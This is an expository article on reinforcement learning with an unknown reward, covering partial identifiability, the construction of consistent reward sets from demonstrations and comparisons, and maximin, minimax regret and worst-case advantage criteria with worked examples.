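# Optimising Against the Worst-Case Reward: When Pessimism About an Unknown Objective Is Justified

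## Why a learner is left with many possible objectives

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to maximise a numerical score, the reward. The reward represents what the designer wants, but for most tasks nobody can write it down exactly. Designers instead provide indirect evidence by demonstrating good behaviour, saying which of two behaviours they prefer, or writing a rough reward and hoping it is close enough. This evidence usually fits many different reward functions, and the program still has to act. One option is to optimise against the worst-case reward, which means considering every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the behaviour whose lowest score across them is highest.

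*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives three reasons why a designer cannot simply state the objective. People find it very hard to put exact numbers on how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. The numbers have to cover every situation and every action. And people tend to confuse what is good now with what leads to good things later, so a corridor can seem valuable only because it leads to a pleasant room.

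### Policies, values and occupancy measures

The usual model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for where the process starts. At each step the learner observes the current state s and takes an action a. The learner then receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. These transition probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation.

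A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it earns on average.

One can compute that total step by step through time, but there is a second way, and worst-case methods for rewards lean on it heavily. Instead of asking what the policy earns at each moment, ask how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The answer is the policy's occupancy measure:

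μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · (probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the link to value by changing the order of the sums. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of the probability of that pair times r(s, a). Discount each step, add the steps up, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair:

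value of π under r = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

This is an inner product of two lists of numbers. The first list depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward, and the second is the reward. So for a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the value, and if a reward is the average of two others, the policy's value is the average of its values under those two. The reward itself can vary arbitrarily from state to state.

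The occupancy measures that policies can achieve also form a convenient set. For each state, the discounted visits must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow in from other states, and these linear equations, together with the requirement that no entry is negative, carve out a convex shape with flat faces. Any point in the shape corresponds to a policy, which one recovers by dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a point in this shape. (Some authors multiply μ by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to one. That rescales every value equally and changes no comparison.)

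When there are very many states, the list of rewards is too long to reason about directly. A common shortcut is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the state, such as speed or the kind of ground underfoot. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) write a policy's value as the weights times its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects. With five features, five numbers then describe everything about a policy that affects its value. This shortcut assumes that the features cover everything the designer cares about. If they leave something out, the true reward is not among the candidates, and caution about the candidates gives no protection.

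### Demonstrations, comparisons and proxy rewards

A demonstration records the states an expert met and the actions the expert took, but not the rewards. Imitation learning aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, also aims to find the reward the expert was pursuing, partly because a reward can guide action in situations the expert never faced. Inferring the reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two relate, for instance that the expert acts optimally or nearly so, or makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. Economists have studied much the same problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice, for example in workers' choices of jobs or physicians' choices of treatments. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves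 that under standard assumptions the two fields use the same probabilistic model.

Comparisons require less of people, who only have to say which of two stretches of behaviour, or two answers from a language model, is better. A program then fits a reward function that makes the recorded choices probable. This is the usual first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The last kind of evidence is a proxy reward, a written or learned reward that stands in for the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a proxy as unavoidable because it assumes the true reward is too complex to codify. A learner ordinarily optimises the proxy as if it were correct. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating it as evidence about the true reward instead. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states the assumption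 behind this approach, which is that designers are likely to pick proxies that lead to high true reward in the training environment. Under that assumption, a proxy is weak evidence about anything the training environment lacked. If the environment had no ice, for example, the reward that the proxy assigns to ice may be accidental.

These kinds of evidence overlap in practice. For example, a reward fitted to comparisons becomes a proxy once a program starts to optimise it.

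### What more data cannot settle

Suppose a man watches his neighbour walk to the station every morning, and she always keeps to the pavement. Perhaps she dislikes walking on grass, or perhaps the pavement is just the shortest route. Both explanations predict the same steps, so watching her for a year tells him no more about her reason than watching her for a week. Then the council takes down a fence, which opens a short cut across a lawn. If she prefers pavement she will go round, and if she prefers short walks she will cut across. A robot that had learned its errands from her earlier walks would have to choose between the two routes with no evidence of which she would prefer.

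Partial identifiability means that even unlimited evidence of a given kind leaves several rewards possible. It differs from an ordinary shortage of data, which more data would fix. A real learner usually has both problems, and both enlarge its consistent set, the set of rewards that its evidence does not rule out.

The problem is old and severe when a learner infers a reward from demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) states that an expert's behaviour is optimal under a candidate reward exactly when no achievable occupancy measure scores higher than the expert's. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because every policy then earns the same. Any positive multiple of a reward that passes also passes. Kang shows that one can also shift credit between a state and the states that follow it in endlessly many ways without changing any of the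 expert's choices, even when those choices are noisy and so reveal something about the strength of preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour.

Comparisons also leave more than one possible objective. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in general no single reward function fits a set of preferences best, unless one already knows the reward of some reference action. Where choices depend only on differences in reward, this is because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given question doesn't change any comparison between those answers.

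That last ambiguity does not harm a program that only has to find the best answer, because the best answer stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, focus on which rewards a source of data fails to distinguish and whether the intended use requires distinguishing them. If every remaining candidate leads to the same outcome in that use, the learner can choose any of them without loss. The two explanations of the neighbour's habit are interchangeable only while the fence stands, and this dependence on the environment seems to be typical. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that rewards explaining the same behaviour in one environment can call for different behaviour in another.

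### Unknown rewards and unknown dynamics

Planning for the worst case is older than reward learning, but the classical work on it, in robust control and robust Markov decision processes (MDPs), mostly assumes that the designer knows the objective and is unsure how the world responds. For example, a wheel may slip more than the model predicts. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a 2024 survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, explains that standard MDPs require exact transition probabilities, while robust MDPs replace them with a set of possible ones. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst transitions in the set. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) treats this as the standard objective for robust reinforcement learning.

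Lessons about uncertain transitions need care when applied to uncertain rewards, even though the two problems look alike on paper. One reason is that rewards are harder to observe. An engineer who is unsure how often a robot's wheel slips can drive the robot and count the slips, because each transition is visible. Nobody can observe a reward in the same way. Regan and Boutilier call the observable reward of the reinforcement learning literature a "convenient fiction", outside simple settings with an objective measure of performance. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) also treats rewards as harder to specify than transition probabilities.

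The other reason is that value is linear in the reward but generally not in the transition probabilities. The chance of following a two-step path to a state is the product of two transition probabilities, and longer paths multiply more of them. To keep the problem solvable, methods that plan for uncertain transitions therefore tend to assume that the worst case can occur in each state independently of the others. Grand-Clément shows that uncertain rewards need no such assumption. With a finite list of candidate rewards, finding the policy with the best worst-case value is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Huang and colleagues remark that planning for worst-case transitions yields very pessimistic policies. This is not evidence that planning for worst-case rewards does the same, though it may for other reasons.

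An example from Grand-Clément shows how much a learner can lose by not knowing the reward. The problem has one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the learner does not know which is which. If it takes the first action with probability x, its worst-case value is the smaller of x and 1 − x, divided by 1 − γ. This is highest when the learner chooses between the actions with equal probability at every step. With γ = 0.9, that guarantees a value of 5, whereas a learner that knew the better action would get 10. If the learner could see its rewards, it could try one action at random, find out which is better, and keep to that one. Its average value would then be 9.5, so nearly all of the loss in this case comes from never seeing the reward.

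However, what the learner can achieve depends a good deal on exactly which rewards are in the set. If the candidates also include every blend of the two rewards, the worst blend gives a half for either action, and observing the rewards received gains nothing over the guaranteed 5.

### Pick one, average, or guard against the worst

A learner left with several possible rewards can pick one and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli, who classify existing methods by how they handle the ambiguity, find many that do this. The choice need not be wholly arbitrary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early tie-breaking rule, maximum margin, which favours a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a clear margin. But such a rule provides no evidence that the chosen reward is the true one, and the resulting policy can fail badly if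 the true reward is one of the others.

The learner can instead weight each candidate by how plausible it is and maximise the weighted average of the values. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so in a given environment its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward, and the learner can plan for that single reward in the ordinary way. The weights are hard to choose, however. Lazzati and Metelli show that even an apparently neutral choice, equal weight on all rewards within fixed bounds, makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen the expert act.

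Optimising against the worst case requires a set of candidate rewards, but no weights on them. It also requires a definition of "worst", which could be a policy's lowest value under any candidate reward or its largest shortfall from the best policy for that reward. The problem does not in general reduce to planning for one reward fixed in advance, because the least favourable reward changes with the policy.

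*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes a small experiment that compares picking any reward that fits the evidence with guarding against the worst case. The task is to estimate how strongly a simulated person, Alice, prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left, given six pieces of feedback about her tastes. The true answer is 0.39, but rewards that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback does not settle which driver she prefers. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by up to twice as much.

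The guarantee holds, but a possible error of 0.82 on a quantity of 0.39 makes it a weak basis for action. It is probably most useful here as a warning to collect more feedback before relying on the estimate. When a learner must choose a policy, caution can also reduce performance, because a policy that protects against an unlikely reward may earn less under the likely ones. The question is when a learner should accept that loss rather than choose one plausible reward or average over them all.

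## Working out which rewards the evidence allows

To guard against the worst case, a learner first has to work out the set of rewards consistent with its evidence. Including many far-fetched rewards makes the policy overly cautious, but a very small set may leave out the true reward.

### From evidence to constraints

Write J_π(r) for the value of policy π under reward r, J*(r) for the highest value that any policy reaches under r, and E for the expert's policy. When a person compares two recorded stretches of behaviour, G₁(r) and G₂(r) are the total rewards that r assigns to each. Lazzati and Metelli treat every piece of evidence as a statement that the true reward lies in some set. The standard cases are:

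| Evidence | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|
| The expert is optimal | J_E(r) = J*(r) |
| The expert is within ε of optimal | J_E(r) ≥ J*(r) − ε |
| The expert maximises reward plus λ times entropy (randomness) | E maximises J_π(r) + λ · entropy(π) |
| A person likes the second stretch at least as much as the first | G₁(r) ≤ G₂(r) |
| A person picks the first stretch with probability q | q = e^G₁(r) / (e^G₁(r) + e^G₂(r)) |

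The expert is nearly optimal under a reward r if J_π(r) − J_E(r) ≤ ε for every policy π that the expert could have followed instead. Each of these inequalities is linear in r, so the rewards that satisfy it lie on one side of a hyperplane. The set of rewards that satisfy all of them is therefore convex, which means that any weighted average of two allowed rewards is also allowed.

The full list of conditions is too long to write out because it has one for each policy. Ten states with four actions each already give more than a million policies, even without randomisation. Huang and colleagues therefore test candidate rewards one at a time. They use ordinary planning to find the best policy for the candidate, then compare its value with the expert's. If the gap exceeds ε, the candidate fails, and the condition it violates is the one for the policy they just found.

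*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a shorter list of conditions instead. It adds one unknown number v(s) for each state and requires that, for every action a, v(s) is at least r(s, a) plus γ times the expected v of the next state. Any v that meets this requirement is at least as high as the best achievable value from each state. So if the average of v over the starting states exceeds the expert's value by no more than ε, the expert is within ε of optimal. The list has one linear condition for each state-action pair and one more for the expert.

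The choice of ε can change which rewards the evidence allows. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an expert takes the top of two routes, which earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. Under the second reward, the expert earns 20 less than the bottom route would have, so that reward is allowed if ε is 25 but ruled out if ε is 10.

An entropy-regularised expert takes better actions more often, but not always. This reveals much more, because the probabilities show how much better one action is than another. If the expert visits every state, Lazzati and Metelli give the surviving rewards as

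r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · (expected V of the next state) + λ · log E(a | s)

where V can be any list of numbers, one for each state. With 100 states and 5 actions a reward has 500 entries, and this leaves only 100 numbers free. For an optimal expert who never randomises, the last term is zero for the action the expert takes and any number at or below zero for the others. That leaves 500 free numbers, although 400 of them cannot be positive. The tighter set comes from a stronger assumption, namely that the expert randomises in exactly this way and that the learner knows λ.

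A comparison without noise gives a single inequality. A probabilistic comparison gives an equation, because taking logarithms turns the last row of the table into G₁(r) − G₂(r) = log(q / (1 − q)). If people choose the first stretch 73 per cent of the time, q is 0.73 and the first stretch is worth about 1 more than the second. But the learner has to know q, which means asking the same question many times. One answer only makes some rewards more probable than others, which is more useful to a learner that works with a probability distribution over rewards than to one that needs a set of possible rewards.

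*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a complete collection of comparisons leaves less ambiguity about the reward than a complete collection of demonstrations. A demonstration only ranks the expert's path above others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two paths. But a real learner receives only a handful of comparisons, and one demonstration by an optimal expert can easily rule out more rewards than one comparison does. A proxy reward can also define a set of possible rewards, for instance all those that correlate with it well enough on ordinary behaviour.

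### Several experts

A reward has to satisfy every constraint, so the set of rewards consistent with several pieces of evidence is the intersection of the sets consistent with each piece. Huang and colleagues use this to combine evidence from experts who work in different environments. Each environment has its own dynamics and each expert has their own ε, but all share the same reward weights. The neighbour's walks before and after the fence came down would be evidence from two such environments.

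The experts need not be optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set. Suppose that rewards are non-negative and sum to one, that each policy's discounted visits also sum to one, and that the earlier demonstrators between them visited n state-action pairs. Consider the reward that assigns 1/n to each of those pairs and zero to all others. Every earlier demonstrator achieves the maximum return under this reward, so their demonstrations cannot rule it out. A new demonstrator who makes a fraction α of its discounted visits to other pairs falls short of that maximum by α/n, which rules out the reward if the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than α/n. With n = 50 and α = 0.2, ε has to be below 0.004, a fifth of the 0.02 reward for each visited pair.

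The same paper proves that the set can converge on the right rewards even if no demonstrator comes near the ideal policy, provided that the demonstrations have enough coverage and the ε values are tight. It also constructs data on which two common methods, which fit one reward to all the demonstrations at once, keep a fixed error while the error bound for the set shrinks towards zero. These results require somebody to know how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy under a reward that nobody has written down, which seems hard in practice.

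### Why the set needs a bound

If a reward fits the behaviour of an optimal expert, so does any scaled-up version of it, and regret grows in the same proportion. Worst-case regret can therefore be infinite unless the size of rewards is limited.

Lazzati and Metelli show this with a small counterexample. An expert faces three actions in a starting state and takes the first. The learner then has to act in a new environment, where one of the other actions leads to a second state. Two rewards that fit the demonstration cause the trouble:

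- The first pays nothing for any of the three actions and k for every step in the second state. It fits because it makes all policies equally good in the expert's environment. A learner that copies the expert in the new environment earns nothing and misses γk / (1 − γ), which is 9k when γ is 0.9.
- The second pays k for the expert's action and k in the second state, but nothing for the other two actions. A learner that departs from the expert's action now loses an amount proportional to k.

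The demonstration does not limit k, so every policy has infinite worst-case regret. The criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

The usual remedy is to limit the rewards by assumption. Huang and colleagues keep every weight between −1 and 1. Others require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, or the list of weights to have length at most one (the square root of the sum of squares). If two features have equal weight, that weight can be as high as 1 under the first rule, 0.71 under the length rule and 0.5 under the sum rule. The choice of bound therefore affects how bad the outcome can be when several features go wrong together. Lazzati and Metelli object that it is unclear what bias comes from choosing one bounded set over another.

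### What a learner can guarantee with no evidence

*Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies the extreme case in which every linear reward with weights of length at most one is possible. If ψ is a policy's feature expectations, scaled by 1 − γ, and w is the vector of reward weights, the policy's value is w · ψ. The worst weights point in the opposite direction to ψ and give a value of −‖ψ‖, where ‖ψ‖ is the length of ψ. With no evidence about the reward, a single policy can guarantee only this value, so the maximin policy is the one with the shortest ψ.

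Suppose the features record which of four kinds of ground the learner is on, so that the entries of ψ are the shares of time it spends on each and sum to one. The learner divides its time equally among the four, because that guarantees −0.5, whereas staying on one kind of ground guarantees only −1. No policy can guarantee more than zero, because the opposite of every possible reward is also possible.

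This behaviour depends on how the weights are bounded. If each weight can instead lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst reward puts −1 on all four kinds of ground, whatever the policy. Both policies then guarantee −1, so there is no longer a reason to spread out.

Zahavy and colleagues also let the learner prepare several policies and pick the best one after seeing the reward. When the features are shares of this kind, having this choice still cannot raise the guarantee above −1/√d, where d is the number of features. The reward might put −1/√d on every feature, and then every policy earns −1/√d. With four features the limit is −0.5, which the single evenly spread policy already reaches.

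Preparing for bad rewards did help on typical ones, however. The method repeatedly finds the worst reward for its current collection of policies, trains a policy for that reward and adds it to the collection. On 500 random rewards in a small grid world, it needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while two simpler ways of building a collection needed seven and nine. This suggests that caution may not hurt performance on typical rewards, but the learner in this test saw each reward before choosing a policy, which a learner with an unknown objective cannot do.

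### When the set is too large

A learner can have plenty of evidence and still be able to rule out few rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly but does not know how rational the person is. They describe the person by a reward R and a planner p, whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

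Any reward can explain a person's behaviour, given a suitable planner. In particular, every explanation has an opposite that fits equally well. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. If −p is the planner that produces, for each reward, the behaviour p would produce for its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because the two explanations can predict the same behaviour in all of them.

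A policy's regret under R is the best value minus its own value, and its regret under −R is its own value minus the worst value, with all values measured under R. The two regrets add up to the whole range from worst to best, so at least one of them is half the range or more. If the evidence allows both R and −R, every policy therefore risks at least half of the largest possible regret, a result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

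Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange explanations can't be ruled out as too complicated, because they are often simpler than the sensible one. A person who wants nothing and follows a fixed routine can be described very briefly once the routine is known, whereas a realistic account of human wants and biases is long. Their argument has to assume a reasonable language for these descriptions, since how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it.

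Nobody who builds a robot starts from total ignorance about rationality. Builders make assumptions about it, such as the value of ε and the noise model in the table above. The result shows that these assumptions cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, so they have to come from another source, such as people's shared judgements about what counts as a mistake.

### When the set leaves out the true reward

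Stronger assumptions make the set smaller, but they may be false. In the example of the two routes, suppose the learner assumes the expert is exactly optimal and considers every blend of the two rewards. The top route earns at least 90 under every blend that makes the expert optimal, so a learner that follows it appears to be guaranteed 90. But if the second reward is the true one, the learner gets only 70. The guarantee fails because the expert was 20 short of optimal under that reward, so the assumption excluded it from the set.

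Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard models are also not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

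A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can rule out the true reward. Suppose an expert turns down a reward of 1 now for a reward of 1.2 ten steps later. This is sensible if the expert's discount factor is γ = 0.99, since the later reward is then worth about 1.09 today. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the later reward must be at least 2.87, which excludes the true value of 1.2.

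Bad assumptions may not show up as a contradiction, where no reward fits all the evidence. Constant rewards, such as zero everywhere, satisfy every constraint that comes from treating the demonstrations as those of an optimal or nearly optimal expert. Unless the learner excludes constant rewards, such demonstrations can never rule out every reward.

### Calibrating the set on held-out decisions

Instead of trusting an assumed ε, a learner can choose the size of the set by checking it against decisions it has not yet used. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, do this for problems such as suggesting routes to drivers. Each driver picks the route that seems cheapest, but drivers misjudge the cost of each road. The method, in outline:

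1. Fit a single list of costs to one part of the data.
2. For each decision in the other part, find the list of costs closest in direction to the fitted one that would make the decision optimal, and record the angle between them.
3. Choose an angle large enough to cover the desired share of these decisions. With 99 held-out decisions and a target of 90 per cent, this is the 90th smallest angle.
4. Treat every list of costs within that angle as possible, and suggest the route whose highest cost over the set is lowest.

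If the next driver resembles the earlier ones, then at least 90 per cent of the time the set contains costs that explain that driver's choice. Those costs need not be the true ones. To bound the loss under the true costs, Lin and colleagues also assume that drivers' perceptions are close to the truth on average, and choices alone cannot confirm that.

In simulations with 1,000 decision makers, the method reduced the loss under the true costs, compared with trusting the fitted costs, by 20 to 30 per cent on route problems and by 40 to 57 per cent on problems of packing items within a budget. A target of 50 per cent was enough to achieve most of the gain. Raising the target further, to cover nearly every decision, left performance level or made it slightly worse. With only 160 decisions to learn from, the method did not help, because there was too little data to both fit the costs and calibrate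 the set.

Related work calibrates sets of outcomes rather than objectives. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines a calibrated set with a maximin choice to guarantee a level of utility with a chosen probability. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) estimates how often the true outcome falls outside the set, and how much regret the cautious decision brings, for sets of increasing size. The first method needs recorded outcomes to calibrate on, but a learner with an unknown reward has no recorded rewards.

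### Whether the evidence is good enough

Even a correct set may be too wide for the task. Lazzati and Metelli propose a test in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They separate the feedback, which is what the learner knows about the reward, from the application, which is what it wants to do with it. An application consists of the available choices x and a loss L(r, x), the harm from choosing x if r is the true reward. For planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. The uninformativeness of the feedback for that application is then

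min over x of ( max over r in the consistent set of L(r, x) )

or, in words, the worst-case loss of the best available choice. If this number is acceptable, the learner can go ahead. If it is too high, no choice is safe enough and the learner needs more feedback or has to settle for a weaker guarantee. The number belongs to the feedback and the application together, so evidence that is good enough for one task may not be for another.

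An earlier test, from Skalse and colleagues, checks whether the same choice is best under all the remaining rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show why a number is more useful than a pass or fail. Suppose a learner has three actions and two possible rewards. The first reward assigns the actions values of 1, 0 and 0, and the second assigns them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best action differs between the two rewards, so the evidence fails the earlier test. But under either reward, the first action falls short of the best action by at most Δ, which hardly matters if Δ is small.

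Their suggestion that an even mixture of the first two actions would be better still is wrong when Δ is small, because the mixture loses a half if the first reward is true. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1 / (1 + Δ) and loses at most Δ / (1 + Δ). When Δ = 0.1, it loses at most about 0.09, compared with 0.1 for the first action alone.

The test does not check whether the set is correct. If a false assumption has made the set too narrow, the uninformativeness will be low and the learner will be unjustifiably confident.

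Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, computes the uninformativeness for one application, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It produced the estimate of Alice's preference between the two drivers. The algorithm searches the consistent set for the rewards that make the difference between the policies largest and smallest, and the uninformativeness is half the gap between those two values. Each search alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for breaking a constraint. The data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Assuming that the expert is exactly optimal violates that condition, since no reward can make a policy better than optimal, so the guarantee then applies only with some allowance for error.

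Choosing a policy by its worst-case regret is harder. The difference in value between two fixed policies is linear in the reward, but regret compares the chosen policy with the best policy for each reward r, which changes with r. The best policy's value, J*(r), is convex in r, so finding the reward with the largest regret means maximising a convex function, and no efficient general method for that is known.

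## Choosing what the worst case is measured against

A learner can measure how bad an outcome is by regret, by the value it earns, or by how much it earns compared with a policy that people already trust. These measures can lead to different behaviour even when the set of possible rewards stays the same.

Each of the three usual criteria judges a policy π by its result under the least favourable reward r in the consistent set:

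- Maximin: choose π to maximise the minimum over r of J_π(r).
- Minimax regret: choose π to minimise the maximum over r of J*(r) − J_π(r).
- Worst-case advantage: choose π to maximise the minimum over r of J_π(r) − J_ref(r), where J_ref(r) is the value of a reference policy, such as the expert's.

All three maximise the lowest value of J_π(r) − b(r), where b(r) is a benchmark. The benchmark is zero for maximin, the best achievable value for minimax regret and the reference policy's value for worst-case advantage. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) describes minimax regret as a comparison with the best possible baseline. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951, without endorsing it, as a less pessimistic alternative to Abraham Wald's maximin.

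### Two routes under three criteria

The two routes from Huang and colleagues show how the criteria can give different results. The expert takes the top route, and ε is large enough to allow both rewards.

| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret | Lowest advantage over expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | −10 |
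| Top with probability 1/3 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 6.7 | −6.7 |

Under maximin, the learner takes the bottom route, because 90 is the highest value it can guarantee. Huang and colleagues recommend this choice.

If the learner maximises its worst-case advantage over the expert, it copies the expert and takes the top route. The bottom route would earn 20 more than the expert under reward 2 but 10 less under reward 1, and only the shortfall counts in the worst case. Huang and colleagues point out that apprenticeship learning gives the same answer. This form of imitation aims to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward.

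Under minimax regret, the learner randomises between the routes. If it takes the top route with probability p, its regret is 10(1 − p) under reward 1 and 20p under reward 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are about 6.7. A learner that has to commit to one route takes the bottom one, and its largest regret is 10.

The figure of 6.7 is an average over the learner's randomisation. If reward 2 is true, the learner still has a one in three chance of losing 20 on each trip. Grand-Clément notes that randomised decisions can also be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the decision is how to treat a patient.

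The appropriate criterion depends on what the numbers mean. If the robot breaks down whenever it earns less than 80, only the bottom route is safe. If the robot is replacing the expert and its owner will object to any drop in performance, the top route is easier to defend.

The worst case also depends on what the learner knows when it fixes its policy. In another example from Grand-Clément, a learner starts in one of two states, and the rewards that hurt it most in one state help it most in the other. If it knows it will start in the second state, the maximin policy is to always take the safe action there, which guarantees zero. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take the safe action there only half the time, which raises its overall guarantee from zero to 0.25.

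### Comparing with a trusted policy

A reference policy has zero advantage over itself. A learner that maximises worst-case advantage therefore never adopts a policy that does worse than the reference under any reward in the set. This guarantee is attractive when the learner replaces a system that already works.

The drawback of measuring the worst case against a baseline policy is that the baseline's decisions stay in place wherever the evidence is ambiguous. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows this for medical and similar treatments, where hidden factors may have influenced who received a treatment in the past. If the data leave open whether the treatment helps or harms a certain kind of person, the best rule under this criterion keeps the baseline decision for them, whether or not that decision was good.

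An engineer should compare the two policies under the same reward. Suppose the old policy earns 100 or 40, depending on which reward is true, and a new policy earns 105 or 45. The new policy is better by 5 either way. But an engineer who compares the new policy's worst result, 45, with the old policy's usual 100 would reject it. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives a similar example with uncertain dynamics, in which planning for the new policy's worst case alone leads to rejecting even the optimal policy.

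### The zero point of a reward

Adding a constant to a reward at every step adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Grand-Clément notes that this leaves the optimal policies for that reward unchanged. But it can change the maximin policy.

Suppose reward 1 is lower by 5 at every step. With γ = 0.9, this subtracts 50 from the value of both routes, so under reward 1 the top route now earns 50 and the bottom route 40. The subtraction doesn't change which route is preferred under reward 1, since the top is still better by 10. But 50 and 40 are now the lowest values of the two routes, so the maximin learner switches to the top.

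Such shifts do not affect regret or worst-case advantage, because the constant appears in both of the values being compared and cancels. Minimax regret is the same as maximin after shifting the rewards so that the best policy's value is the same under every reward. In the two-route example, subtracting 10 from reward 1 makes the best value 90 under both rewards. The maximin learner then takes the top route with probability 1/3, the same as under minimax regret.

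The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* explains how this problem can arise by accident. Suppose a robot can choose between two actions, and its designer describes the second with features that are all zero. The second action then earns zero under every possible reward, which makes it the reference policy. A maximin robot will choose it unless the first action is better under every possible reward.

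The paper's conclusion is that "rewards need a reference point", and it compares three of them in a small grid world containing a kind of ground that the designer had not anticipated:

- The starting state is worth zero under every reward. A robot that is very unsure about the rewards then tends to stay where it is.
- The average features that the robot would collect in the training environment are worth zero. The robot then tends to repeat its training behaviour.
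- The benchmark for each reward is a measure of how much reward is available in the environment, which makes the comparison similar to regret.

Training behaviour worked best as the reference point. The paper suggests that this was because the test environment closely resembled the training environment, and that the right choice will vary with the situation.

### The scale of a reward

Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves its optimal policies unchanged, but it changes regret. If reward 1 is multiplied by 10, the top route earns 1,000 under it and the bottom route 900. The bottom route's worst-case regret is then 100, while the top route's is still 20. A learner that has to commit to one route therefore switches from the bottom to the top, as it would at any multiple above 2. If the learner can mix, the probability of taking the top route rises from 1/3 to 5/6.

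Maximin has the same weakness. Halving reward 1 gives values of 50 and 45, which makes the top route the maximin choice.

Choices with a known amount of randomness fix the scale, but demonstrations by an exactly optimal expert leave it open.

Comparing policies with a reference policy solves part of the problem. Shifting or rescaling the rewards does not change whether a policy does at least as well as the reference under every reward, because that depends only on the sign of each difference. But several policies may pass this test, and which of them has the largest guaranteed gain still depends on how the rewards are scaled. The comparison also assumes that the learner can work out the reference policy's value under each reward, and that the reference is good enough to be worth matching.

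Another repair is to normalise every reward to the same mean and variance. For each reward, the learner computes the values of some collection of policies, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the collection is the two routes, the top route scores 1 under reward 1 and −1 under reward 2, and the bottom route scores the reverse. Under both maximin and minimax regret, the learner then takes each route half the time.

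This assumes that the same amount is at stake under every reward. The 10-point difference between the routes under reward 1 now counts as much as the 20-point difference under reward 2. That may be a serious mistake if reward 1 concerns minor delays and reward 2 concerns injuries.

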